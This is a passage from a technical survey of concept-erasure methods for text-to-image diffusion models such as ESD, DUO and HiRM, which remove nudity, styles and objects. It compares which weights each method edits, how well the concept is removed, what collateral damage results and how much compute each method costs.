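Forget-Me-Not barely changed general image quality, but the attack nearly always brought objects and nudity back. These results suggest that the edit is shallow, weakening one link between the concept's name and its image while leaving most of the model unchanged. The exception was Van Gogh's style, where the attack succeeded less often against Forget-Me-Not than against concept ablation (72 percent) or UCE (96 percent). This fits Forget-Me-Not's large drop in memorization score for that style.

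A success rate near 100 percent doesn't show that the attack was necessary, because ordinary prompts may also still produce the concept. Much of the nudity survived Forget-Me-Not without an attack. On the I2P prompts, *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) lists 424 exposed body parts for Forget-Me-Not, compared with 646 for the unedited model and 312 for ESD-x. Forget-Me-Not reduced the count of exposed female breasts by only 15 percent, from 183 to 155. Most of these prompts never name nudity, so they contain little for a word-based method to act on.

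These figures may understate how well Forget-Me-Not works when carefully tuned. Its settings have to suit each concept, and a team testing many methods may not tune it as thoroughly as its inventors would. But anyone who uses the method has to do the same tuning, and should test each concept separately.

### Later methods that also change weights

Some newer methods still target attention but restrict the loss to the part of the image that shows the concept. The Forget-Me-Not instructions already suggest this for people, using only the pixels of the face. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) makes this restriction part of its method, following MACE. A separate segmentation model marks where the concept is, and training lowers the attention of the concept's tokens only inside that area. Since suppressing attention can damage denoising, the method applies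 the ordinary diffusion loss to the rest of the image.

Another option is to pull the concept's attention map toward a reference map instead of toward zero. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe DUGE, which does this, in their survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. DUGE also trains on a safe concept with the ordinary diffusion loss, so it too restores the training signal that Forget-Me-Not left out.

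Chen and colleagues used their finding about the end marker to edit the weights without training on attention maps. TRCE's first stage solves UCE's equation for the key and value projections, but with the end marker's vector in place of the keyword's. For example, it maps the end marker of "a nude person" to that of a similar prompt about a clothed person. When the training prompts used only one synonym for the concept, prompts from several attacks still produced nudity 57 percent of the time. With 20 synonyms, the rate fell to 10 percent, and the FID rose only from 10.9 to 11.9. The second stage fine-tunes the self-attention layers and the query projections.

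*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* addresses the lack of a stopping point. Forget-Me-Not's loss reaches its minimum only when attention is zero, so training keeps pushing for as long as it runs. The push-pull method trains the key and value projections with two losses that switch off once the edit has gone far enough. Let $p$ be the target's vector, $g$ the anchor's, $W_0$ the original projection and $W$ the new one:

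$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}=\max\big(\cos(Wp,W_0p)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}}=\max\!\Big(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\cos(Wp,W_0g)}{\cos(W_0p,W_0g)},\,0\Big).$$

The first loss moves the target's output away from its original value until the similarity between the two drops to $m_{\text{push}}$. The second makes the output keep a set fraction of its original similarity to the anchor. With $m_{\text{pull}}=0.4$, a target that started at 0.9 has to stay above 0.36, and one that started at 0.4, above 0.16. The method averages both losses over the concept's tokens and the end marker, so it also covers the second route. Another loss keeps the noise prediction for the empty prompt unchanged at the noisiest step.

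On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method balanced removal and preservation better than ESD, UCE, MACE and four other methods for celebrities, styles, and characters and products. For nudity, it did about as well as the best of them. However, the other methods had only the anchor to preserve, with no list of related concepts. This is a fair test of how erasure affects concepts nobody thought to list, but it puts methods that rely on such a list, such as UCE, at a disadvantage.

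Attention maps can also help diagnose edits made by other methods. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) compared erased models on prompts that name the target. Attention tended to be scattered over irrelevant parts of the image when erasure had failed, and concentrated when it had worked. This correlation across methods doesn't show that scattered attention causes the failure. A map also can't replace a count of how often the concept appears.

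### Methods that act only during generation

Some related methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates an image. Li and colleagues' method takes the vectors of the unwanted word and all the end markers, finds the main components they share and shrinks those components. It then adjusts the text vectors during denoising to weaken the unwanted word's attention maps and preserve those of the other words. The user has to mark the unwanted word in the prompt.

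*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by checking the picture. At two points during denoising, the method estimates the finished image from the current noise prediction and passes the estimate to a detector. If the detector finds the concept at the first check, the method computes an attention map for the concept's name, even if the name isn't in the prompt, and uses the map to locate the concept in the image. It then replaces the cross-attention output in that area with the output for a substitute prompt. After the second check, when mostly details remain to be drawn, it replaces the output everywhere. Meng and colleagues report that most of the concepts they tested then appeared in fewer than 5 percent of images.

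They use the end marker's map to find the concept because a name can have several tokens and the end marker summarizes them all. This summary also lets a concept survive Forget-Me-Not.

CASteer works on what cross-attention adds to the image, not on the attention maps. Gaintseva and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, 50 pairs for a character such as Snoopy and 210 for nudity. They averaged the cross-attention outputs in each group and took the difference, which gives a direction $s$ for the concept in each layer. Scaled to length one, it changes each output $c$ during generation to

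$$c' = c-\beta\,(s^{\top}c)\,s .$$

With $\beta=1$, this removes the concept's component. Gaintseva and colleagues used $\beta=2$, which reverses the component without changing the vector's length. They got the best results by applying the change only where $s^{\top}c$ is positive, meaning the concept is present. That version left 7 exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, compared with 424 for Forget-Me-Not. It also removed Mickey Mouse from images for "a mouse from Disneyland", because it doesn't depend on a particular word.

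A method that acts only during generation is easy to switch off, just like a filter on finished images. But engineers can make CASteer permanent in SDXL and SANA, where cross-attention ends in a plain matrix multiplication. Replacing the output projection $W_O$ with $(I-ss^{\top})W_O$ builds the removal into the model file and adds no time per image. This works only if each layer uses one direction for all denoising steps and skips the check for a positive component. The Stable Diffusion 1.4 results come from using a separate direction for every step, so they don't show how well the permanent version erases.

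## Updating the denoiser beyond its cross-attention layers

Attention re-steering quickly breaks the U-Net when applied to all of it, but its loss doesn't depend on the predicted noise. ESD and concept ablation train on the predicted noise, so training more of the denoiser is a realistic option with them. The two versions of this are easy to confuse. ESD-u trains the 816 million weights outside the cross-attention layers and freezes the 44 million inside them, while the "Full Weights" setting of concept ablation trains all 860 million.

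ESD-u freezes the cross-attention projections, so the word "nudity" produces the same keys and values as before. Training can lower the loss only by changing how the rest of the U-Net uses the features that cross-attention adds to the image. Fine-tuning all the weights can also change the keys and values, so part of the removal may depend on the word.

### Why both the removal and the damage spread

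If training adds $\Delta W$ to a matrix in a convolutional or self-attention layer, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x$, where $x$ is a column of image features. For an edit to a cross-attention key or value projection, an engineer can work out in advance which prompts have $\Delta Wc=0$ and will give the same image as before. Image features vary with the picture, location and denoising step, so an engineer can't do the same for $x$. A picture changes if its features resemble the target's, whatever the prompt. ESD-u can therefore remove nudity that the prompt didn't request, but it also alters harmless pictures with similar skin, shapes or brushwork.

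When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed aspects of it from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x mostly left those pictures alone.

The empty prompt used in guidance also passes through the changed layers. If an edit shifts the predictions for the prompt and the empty prompt by the same $\delta$, the guided result shifts by $\delta$. If it shifts only the prompt's prediction by $\delta$, the guided result shifts by $7.5\,\delta$ at a guidance scale of 7.5. Guidance therefore strengthens an edit tied to specific words far more than a global one.

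Erasing one concept this way can also affect other categories of unsafe content. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u on the single word "nudity" at strength $\eta=3$ and then generated images from the I2P prompts for violence. The share of images that two classifiers flagged as inappropriate fell from 43 percent to 34 percent with ESD-u, and to 41 percent with ESD-x at the same strength. One of the classifiers detects nudity, so part of the drop may reflect less nudity in those images, not less violence.

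### Erasing ten kinds of object

Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each to erase one of the object classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated 500 images of every class with each model and with the original, using the prompt "an image of a [class name]". A standard image classifier then labelled the images. The table gives the share of correct labels before and after the edit.

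| Erased class | Erased class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% → 23.8% | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% → 5.8% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% → 12.6% | 78.2% → 63.2% |

French horns almost vanished, but the edit visibly distorted other objects and lowered their scores by 26 points. The edit to erase churches mostly failed to remove them, though it damaged other objects the least. ESD-u tended to remove the crosses from churches and leave the building, and it removed the ribs of parachutes but often left the parachute. Churches share walls, windows and roofs with many other buildings, which may be why removing their most distinctive feature didn't erase them.

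In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied ESD-u to DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a Stable Diffusion model that other developers had distilled (retrained to produce an image in a few steps). On average, accuracy fell from 64.1 to 1.4 percent for the erased class and from 62.2 to 36.8 percent for the others. Of the ten edits, the French horn edit again did the most damage to other classes. The church edit again removed the least of its target class, in relative terms, and did the least damage to the others.

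These results don't support the 2023 advice to use ESD-u for objects. UCE's closed-form edit of cross-attention, tested on the same ten classes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, reduced the erased class to 2.6 percent and left the others at 79.8 percent. ESD-u might still remove objects that a prompt describes without naming, but every prompt in this test included the object's name.

### The price of more strength

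Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three values of the strength $\eta$ and tested each model on 1,000 images of each of the ten objects.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Fall in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 10 roughly halves the remaining nudity, from 17 to 8 percent of the original amount, but does about five times as much damage to objects. Someone who needs to remove the last few percent may do better to keep the strength low and filter the finished images, at least on a hosted service.

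At strength 1, objects had already become harder to recognize, but the usual quality scores did not show this damage. FID on COCO captions improved from 14.50 to 13.68 at strength 1, then worsened to 17.27 at strength 3. The CLIP score barely changed at either strength.

### Full weights and memorized images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. Kumari and colleagues used concept ablation on eight such images, including a film poster and a phone case, and got the best results by training all the U-Net's weights.

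An anchor concept is harder to choose for a memorized image than for Grumpy Cat, because paraphrases of the caption often reproduce the same image. "Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" uses ChatGPT to paraphrase the caption and ranks the paraphrases by how often they reproduce the image. The three that do so most often join the original caption as target prompts, and the ten that do so least often become anchor prompts. The method then generates 1,000 images from the anchor prompts, discards any copies of the memorized image, and trains the model to treat the target prompts like the anchor prompts.

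To test the result, they measured the share of images that a copy-detection network rated at least 0.5 similar to the memorized image. The average share fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent, and for a picture tied to the video game *The Long Dark*, it fell from 100 percent to zero.

The size of the advantage over other subsets is unclear, because the published rates cover only the original model and the full-weights version. For objects such as R2D2, the three subsets tested performed about equally well. The test prompts were the original captions from the training data, so the result shows that those captions no longer retrieve the pictures, but it doesn't show that the U-Net can't produce them.

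This finding is hard to check on newer models. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 rarely reproduces the images that version 1.4 memorized, so there is much less to remove.

### Comparing the three subsets under one loss

Patel and colleagues also trained ESD-x, ESD-u and the whole U-Net, which they call ESD-all, with the same loss. They erased two celebrities, one at a time, from two versions of DreamShaper. They erased nudity from DreamShaper-V8-LCM and SD-Turbo, another few-step model. The celebrity figures below average the four edits, which all removed the target completely. The counts of exposed body parts come from six sets of prompts meant to produce nudity, and the CLIP scores come from harmless prompts.

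| Weights trained | Other celebrities recognized | Body parts, DreamShaper | CLIP score, DreamShaper | Body parts, SD-Turbo | CLIP score, SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 3,120 | 0.306 | 876 | 0.313 |
| Cross-attention (ESD-x) | 25.7% | 941 | 0.299 | 683 | 0.313 |
| All but cross-attention (ESD-u) | 6.8% | 648 | 0.292 | 33 | 0.259 |
| Whole U-Net (ESD-all) | 3.5% | 225 | 0.285 | 284 | 0.310 |

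Consistent with the conclusions from 2023, training outside cross-attention removed more nudity than ESD-x in both models, while ESD-x preserved more of everything else. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) still follows the original rule when it runs ESD for comparison, training the cross-attention layers for styles and the other layers for nudity and objects.

But ESD-u and full training (ESD-all) aren't interchangeable. In DreamShaper, ESD-all removed more nudity than ESD-u and did slightly more damage. In SD-Turbo, ESD-u removed far more nudity than ESD-all, but its images matched harmless prompts much worse. Nudity counts alone would make ESD-u look like the best of the three methods there, even though it had partly broken the model.

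These models generate images in four steps without guidance, and ESD was designed for very different conditions, so the damage may be smaller in a model that takes 50 steps. The learning rate may also have suited some subsets better than others.

### Limiting the damage

ESD's loss contains only the target prompt. An engineer can add retained prompts, written $c_{\text{keep}}$, and penalize any change in the predictions for them:

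$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{keep}})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{\text{keep}})\big\|_2^2 .$$

This matters more for the broad options than for cross-attention, where a closed-form edit can hold listed concepts fixed by solving an equation. The extra term protects only what the retained prompts cover, and it adds computing time. *Z-Erase* (2026), which works on a newer transformer model, reports about 20 minutes per concept for plain fine-tuning and 35 with its preservation constraint. A larger $\lambda$ also weakens removal. Patel and colleagues, whose method has a similar term, chose $\lambda=100$ for celebrities and 10 for nudity.

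Fewer steps and a lower learning rate also limit the damage. With the Adam optimizer, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. In ESD-u, 1,000 steps at $10^{-5}$ let a weight move by up to about 0.01. Kumari and colleagues trained the full U-Net for 200 steps at $5\times10^{-7}$ when erasing objects and styles, which allows about 0.0001, a hundredth as much. For most of the memorized images they used 800 steps at $10^{-6}$, which allows about 0.0008. These are upper limits, since successive steps often cancel out, but they suggest that "full fine-tuning" can change the weights much less in one paper than in another. However, stopping early can leave the concept partly intact.

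A third way to limit the change is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and learns an addition $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 1,280-by-1,280 matrix and a rank of 32, $B$ and $A$ together have 81,920 weights instead of 1.6 million. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that LoRA can help preserve what the model has already learned. LoRA also restricts the edit, and one small addition may not be enough for a broad concept. Developers who release the model should merge $BA$ into $W$, because anyone can delete a separate LoRA file.

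### DUO: training on pairs of images

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) uses images to specify the content to remove, since a prompt specifies visual content only indirectly. Its method, DUO, trains a rank-32 LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so that the removal depends less on the prompt.

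Training the model to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest could also make it worse at drawing women and forests. DUO therefore pairs each unsafe image with a safe one that differs as little as possible:

1. Generate an image from the prompt "naked".
2. Add noise up to 75 percent of the way through the noise schedule, which destroys details but keeps the rough layout.
3. Remove the noise again with the prompt "dressed" and with "naked" as a negative prompt.
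4. Check both images with NudeNet and regenerate any that came out wrong.

The loss adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training a model from pairs of better and worse outputs. For an image $x$, let

$$\Delta(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|_2^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\|_2^2 ,$$

which is positive if the edited model is worse than the original at denoising $x$. With $x^+$ for the safe image, $x^-$ for the unsafe one and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, the loss is

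$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^+)-\Delta(x^-)]\big)+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_T)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_T)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards the model for getting better at the safe image relative to the unsafe one. Its gradient is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(\beta[\Delta(x^+)-\Delta(x^-)])$, which shrinks as training succeeds. When the bracket reaches $-3/\beta$, this factor is about a tenth of its starting value. A larger $\beta$ makes it shrink sooner and keeps the model closer to the original. The second term keeps the prediction for pure noise $x_T$ from changing. Park and colleagues apply it only to pure noise, which contains no trace of the unsafe image, so that it doesn't preserve what they want to remove. Without this term, strong edits made ordinary pictures unrecognizable.

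About 64 image pairs were enough for DUO to erase nudity. It blocked nearly 90 percent of the attacks tested, and with $\beta=250$ its FID on COCO captions was 13.59, compared with 13.52 for the original model and 14.07 for ESD.

Violence was harder to remove, and Park and colleagues had to train separate LoRAs for blood, suffering, guns and horror and then merge them. FID was 13.37 with $\beta=1000$ but 18.28 with $\beta=500$, so a modest increase in erasure strength made FID much worse. DUO can also damage images of things that look like the target. After removing violence, they checked images of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam, which resemble blood, and found that DUO changed them less than ESD did. They still expect problems when the resemblance is very close.

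DUO also needs an obvious safe counterpart for each unsafe image, which exists for a naked person but not for a French horn. Patel and colleagues therefore dropped the safe image from the preference term when erasing objects, and relied on a retention term to protect other classes. The erased object disappeared completely, and the other classes scored 60.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent before the edit and 36.8 percent with ESD-u.

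Their method, CePU, also replaces the denoising error in the loss. A few-step model learns to predict the same finished image from different noise levels, so CePU measures how much its predictions from two neighbouring levels differ. On the nudity prompts, DUO left 301 exposed body parts in DreamShaper's images and 98 in SD-Turbo's, while CePU left 130 and 6. Both stayed within about 0.002 of the original CLIP scores.

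### Memory, storage and time

Training adds 12 bytes of memory per trained weight, four for the gradient and four for each of Adam's two running averages. ESD also holds two copies of the U-Net, one trained and one frozen, which together take up 6.9 GB in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The total is about 16.7 GB for ESD-u and 7.4 GB for ESD-x, not counting activations. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lists 17.8 GB for ESD, close to the estimate for ESD-u. It also lists 4.3 GB of storage, about the size of the full model, whereas a file with only the new keys and values takes up 77 MB.

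Kumari and colleagues had to cut the batch size from 8 to 4 to fit full-weights training in memory. Training took 3 minutes per 100 steps on two professional graphics cards, or about 6 minutes to erase a style and 24 minutes to erase a memorized image in most cases.

The memory gap between ESD-x and ESD-u is wider in larger models. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), ESD-x trains about 546 million weights in SDXL, which leaves about 2 billion for ESD-u. By the same arithmetic, ESD-u would need about 45 GB for SDXL. Training all 12 billion weights of FLUX.1-dev this way would take 192 GB for a single copy, more than any one graphics card in these experiments has. *GEM* (2026) runs ESD on FLUX through a LoRA with 7.5 million weights, and the training fits on one 80 GB card.

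Training fewer weights doesn't guarantee that an edit will be fast or use little memory, however. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) updates only cross-attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its runs took at least two hours and used 50 GB at a batch size of 5. Preparing the data can also take longer than training. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* lists 9,290 seconds of preparation and 1,120 seconds of fine-tuning for concept ablation of ten concepts. Methods that train on images also need time to prepare data. *VisualErase* takes 14.2 minutes for 1,000 updates on a fast data-center card, not counting the time to make its image pairs.

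### Signs of overreach

A broad edit can damage concepts that have no obvious link to the target, so testing only related concepts can miss the damage. *DriftScope* (2026) searches for the words whose images an edit changed most. After ESD erased nudity, these words included "seal" and "cross". Images for the least affected words changed only somewhat less, which suggests the damage is spread across the model.

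Engineers can look for overreach by generating images from the original and edited models with the same seeds and comparing them in several ways:

- Use an empty prompt. A closed-form edit can hold these images fixed, but a broad edit usually changes them, and a large change is a warning about every other prompt.
- Ask for everyday objects and score each class separately.
- Ask for harmless things that look like the target, such as swimmers and babies after the removal of nudity.
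- Check the CLIP score on harmless prompts, especially when the target's detection rate is close to zero, as it was for ESD-u in SD-Turbo.
- Look at images of the target itself for missing details, such as churches without crosses, and then ask for those details in other settings, such as a cross on a necklace.

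## Updating only the text encoder

An engineer can also leave the U-Net unchanged and fine-tune the text encoder, which produces the 77 vectors the U-Net receives. The encoder computes these vectors before any image exists, so training it can take very little compute. Some methods compare only the encoder's outputs and never run the U-Net. But every prompt passes through the encoder, including the empty prompt used in guidance, so changing it can affect prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

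### What prompts have in common inside the encoder

In the first block's attention layer, a token's queries, keys and values depend only on the token and its position, so they are the same for "bare" in "bare trees" and "bare skin". Other words can influence the token only once attention has mixed them. An edit to the query, key or value matrices that targets "bare" therefore also affects it in harmless prompts, where later calculations have to cancel the effect.

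The start marker is the same in every prompt and has no tokens before it, so the encoder always gives it the same vector. If training changes that vector, the input changes for every image the model generates.

If training changes only one token's row in the text encoder's vocabulary table, every prompt without that token keeps exactly the same vectors. Training any of the 12 transformer blocks can change the vectors for any prompt.

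The methods in this section differ in how much of the text encoder they change. Diff-QuickFix replaces one matrix of 0.6 million weights, HiRM trains one block of 7.1 million, and few-shot unlearning trains about 59 million, nearly half the encoder.

### Few-shot unlearning

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, started from textual inversion, which learns a concept from a few images, but reversed the direction of training. Their method adds noise to an image of the target concept and trains the text encoder so that the U-Net gets *worse* at removing it:

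$$\min_{\phi}\ -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}\big(x_t,\,c_{\phi}(y)\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder's weights, $c_\phi(y)$ is its output for a caption $y$ that names the concept, and $x_t$ is the noisy image. The U-Net's weights $\theta$ stay frozen.

The error has no natural maximum, so training would eventually wreck the encoder. Fuchi and Takagi therefore stop very early. They train on four real images in batches of two, making four passes (eight steps) if the concept is a proper noun and five passes (ten steps) if it is a common noun. At their learning rate of $10^{-5}$, no weight can move by much more than 0.0001.

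They train the feed-forward layers of all 12 blocks and the self-attention layer of the last block, because studies of language models had located factual knowledge in such layers. Their experiments with training different layers also suggested that the feed-forward layers are the main store of knowledge. Causal tracing had instead identified the first self-attention layer of the same encoder, so this is another case where editing worked outside the layer identified by tracing.

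The method has no anchor concept. Fuchi and Takagi expected a slightly displaced text vector to land on a related concept, and their example images fit this. Snoopy became an ordinary dog, Grumpy Cat an ordinary cat, and the Eiffel Tower a different tower. They also erased Snoopy, R2D2 and Mickey Mouse one after another, and the earlier concepts stayed erased.

The table gives CLIP scores after the removal of the Eiffel Tower from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

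| Method | Eiffel Tower (erased) | Tokyo Tower | Triumphal arch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| Few-shot unlearning | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 |
| UCE | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 |
| ESD-x | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 |

Few-shot unlearning did less damage to Tokyo Tower than the other two methods, but it is harder to judge how well it removed the Eiffel Tower. ESD-x has by far the lowest CLIP score, but Fuchi and Takagi point out that its images were unrelated to the prompt, while a picture of some other tower still partly matches "Eiffel Tower". They conclude that the CLIP score is a poor measure of erasure. The main evidence is therefore the example images, and there is no count of how often the Eiffel Tower still appears.

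Erasing Van Gogh's style took seven to eight seconds, compared with an hour for ESD-x and ten minutes for UCE in the same tests. The advantage over UCE probably depends on the set-up, because Moon and colleagues measured 0.1 minutes (about six seconds) for UCE, including data preparation.

### Why training the first block on its own output fails

Nudity is harder to erase by editing the encoder than a landmark is. Lee and colleagues, who developed HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), first tried Diff-QuickFix on 931 of the I2P prompts. It reduced the share of images with nudity from 24.81 to 7.09 percent, but also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.310 to 0.273.

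The second attempt trained the whole first block to output random vectors for nudity prompts. This left only 0.75 percent nudity but lowered the CLIP score to 0.187.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that early layers hold features that many concepts share, and only the last layers combine them into a specific meaning. Nudity depends on combinations of features such as posture and exposed skin. Disrupting the shared features removes nudity but also much else.

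### HiRM: training the first block against the last one

HiRM still changes only the first block but takes its training signal from the end of the encoder. Each step works as follows:

1. Run a prompt for the target concept through all 12 blocks.
2. Compare the last block's vector at each of the 77 positions with a chosen target vector.
3. Send the error back through the 11 frozen blocks and update only the first.

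The first block is now free to change in any way that makes the final vectors move, and it doesn't have to scramble its own output. The random version, HiRM-R, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-c\,\hat r_t\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of positions, $h_t$ is the last block's vector at position $t$, $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length one, and $c=500$ sets how far training pushes. The semantic version, HiRM-S, replaces the random vectors with meaningful ones:

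$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-s_t\big\|_2^2 .$$

For a style or an object, $s_t$ is the encoder's vector for a substitute prompt, which works like an anchor concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of replacing "Van Gogh" with "painting". On UnlearnCanvas, they used substitutes such as "An image in photo style" for styles and "Elephant" for objects.

Nudity has no obvious substitute, so the method calculates one. It encodes pairs of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment" and uses the differences between their encodings to get a nudity vector $v_t$ for each position $t$. The target is $s_t=z_t-v_t$, where $z_t$ is the vector for a nudity prompt at that position.

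Training uses no list of concepts to preserve. The only training prompt is the concept's name for a style or object, or nine terms for nudity, including "naked", "bare", "exposed" and "stripped". One pass over the prompt is one step, so HiRM-R needs 25 to 50 steps and HiRM-S 15 to 30.

The start marker may explain part of the difference between HiRM-R and HiRM-S. If the code applies the formulas to every position, HiRM-R pushes the start marker's vector toward a random one, which affects all prompts. In HiRM-S, the substitute prompt has the same start marker, so the start marker's part of the loss begins at zero and holds its vector in place. The nudity target has the same effect because the start marker's vectors cancel out in $v_t$. HiRM-S preserved ordinary images better, with an FID of 6.75 after nudity removal, compared with 8.05 for HiRM-R.

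### Which output to compare

Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-R with training targets at different depths, always updating only the first block. Within each block, they set the target at the output of either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer. Each cell gives the share of images with nudity, followed by the CLIP score, which is 31.0 for the unedited model.

| Block that supplies the target | Feed-forward output | Attention output |
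|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8%, 18.7 | – |
| 2 | 0.3%, 18.7 | 3.7%, 25.8 |
| 3 | 0.9%, 18.0 | 1.7%, 27.2 |
| 4 | 2.3%, 22.8 | 3.8%, 27.5 |
| 10 | 11.6%, 30.0 | 4.4%, 30.1 |
| 11 | 4.8%, 29.6 | 3.5%, 29.5 |
| 12 | 13.1%, 30.0 | 2.5%, 30.1 |

Targets from the last three blocks preserved ordinary images far better than targets from the first four. Within the last block, however, using the feed-forward output left five times as much nudity as using the attention output. Lee and colleagues used the attention output in their main experiments, so the $h_t$ in their code differs from the block output in their formulas. Someone who implements HiRM from the formulas alone may get a much weaker edit.

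Five runs with different seeds gave between 2.0 and 3.3 percent nudity, so the differences between the last three blocks' attention outputs may be partly due to chance. The gap between 2.5 and 13.1 percent is much too large to be explained that way. Varying $c$ from 300 to 700 made little difference.

On all 4,703 I2P prompts, nudity, measured with a narrower list of body parts, fell from 17.8 percent to 0.96 percent with HiRM-R and 0.66 percent with HiRM-S. The CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.304 and 0.306, respectively. Diff-QuickFix did worse than both on nudity, at 2.02 percent, and on CLIP score, at 0.289.

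### HiRM on UnlearnCanvas

The comparison on UnlearnCanvas covers 51 styles and 20 kinds of object. Each cell gives the benchmark's three scores, one for removal (UA) and two for retention within and across domains (IRA and CRA). Lee and colleagues copied the scores for ESD, UCE, concept ablation and SalUn from those Zhang and colleagues published with the benchmark, and ran the other methods themselves.

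| Method | Component changed | Styles: UA / IRA / CRA | Objects: UA / IRA / CRA | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention | 98.4 / 60.2 / 47.7 | 94.3 / 39.4 / 34.7 | 6.5 GB |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 78.4 / 97.6 / 98.5 | 84.2 / 98.4 / 97.7 | 19.3 GB |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 54.7 / 89.9 / 98.8 | 67.7 / 98.5 / 97.4 | 10.7 GB |
| ESD | Part of the U-Net | 98.6 / 81.0 / 94.0 | 92.2 / 55.8 / 44.2 | 16.3 GB |
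| Concept ablation | Part of the U-Net | 60.8 / 96.0 / 92.7 | 46.7 / 90.1 / 82.0 | 9.5 GB |
| SalUn | Selected U-Net weights | 86.3 / 90.4 / 95.1 | 86.9 / 96.4 / 99.6 | 19.9 GB |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder | 96.4 / 93.9 / 97.1 | 94.0 / 98.4 / 96.2 | 1.6 GB |
| HiRM-R | Text encoder | 95.5 / 89.3 / 97.9 | 93.2 / 98.2 / 92.6 | 1.6 GB |
| HiRM-S | Text encoder | 96.2 / 92.7 / 97.8 | 96.2 / 97.8 / 96.8 | 1.6 GB |

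All three encoder edits removed more than 93 percent of styles and objects and kept at least 89 percent of everything else. None of the U-Net methods reached both levels. The gap is widest for objects, where ESD removed nearly as much as HiRM-S but kept only about half of the other content.

HiRM is hardly better than the older Diff-QuickFix here. On styles, the mean of the three scores is 95.8 percent for Diff-QuickFix and 95.5 percent for HiRM-S. On objects, Diff-QuickFix averages 96.2 percent and HiRM-S 96.9 percent. Taking the training signal from the last block mainly helped with nudity. Methods that work on a model's activations have also come close on objects. The best one in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) averages 95.3 percent, using networks that split activations into separate features.

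The rows for UCE and RECE are hard to reconcile because RECE adds to a UCE edit and should interfere more, yet it kept 98 percent of the other styles while UCE kept 60 percent. The two sets of scores come from different teams, so UCE's poor retention probably reflects its settings more than a weakness of cross-attention. The comparison between RECE and HiRM-S is more informative. HiRM-S scored 18 points higher at removing styles and 12 points higher at removing objects, while RECE preserved other styles slightly better.

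The benchmark also favors encoder edits. Its test prompts all follow one pattern, such as "A Dogs image in Crayon style", and always name the concept, so they don't test whether the model still generates the concept when a prompt describes it without naming it.

HiRM takes 1.6 seconds per concept, according to Lee and colleagues' conference slides. In their paper's comparison, MACE took 175 seconds, SalUn 610 and ESD 7,372 (about two hours). Moon and colleagues, who included data preparation, measured a similar 106 minutes for ESD but 137 minutes for MACE. HiRM needs almost no data preparation, so its speed advantage over methods such as MACE may be larger in practice.

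Erasing several concepts at once does more damage to what the model should keep. Lee and colleagues trained a separate LoRA for each of six styles and averaged them into one encoder. This removed 88 percent of the erased styles and kept 99 percent of objects, but accuracy on the remaining styles dropped to 66 percent. They attribute the drop to the simple averaging and expect better merging methods to help, but haven't tested any.

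### DES: moving unsafe prompts to distant safe ones

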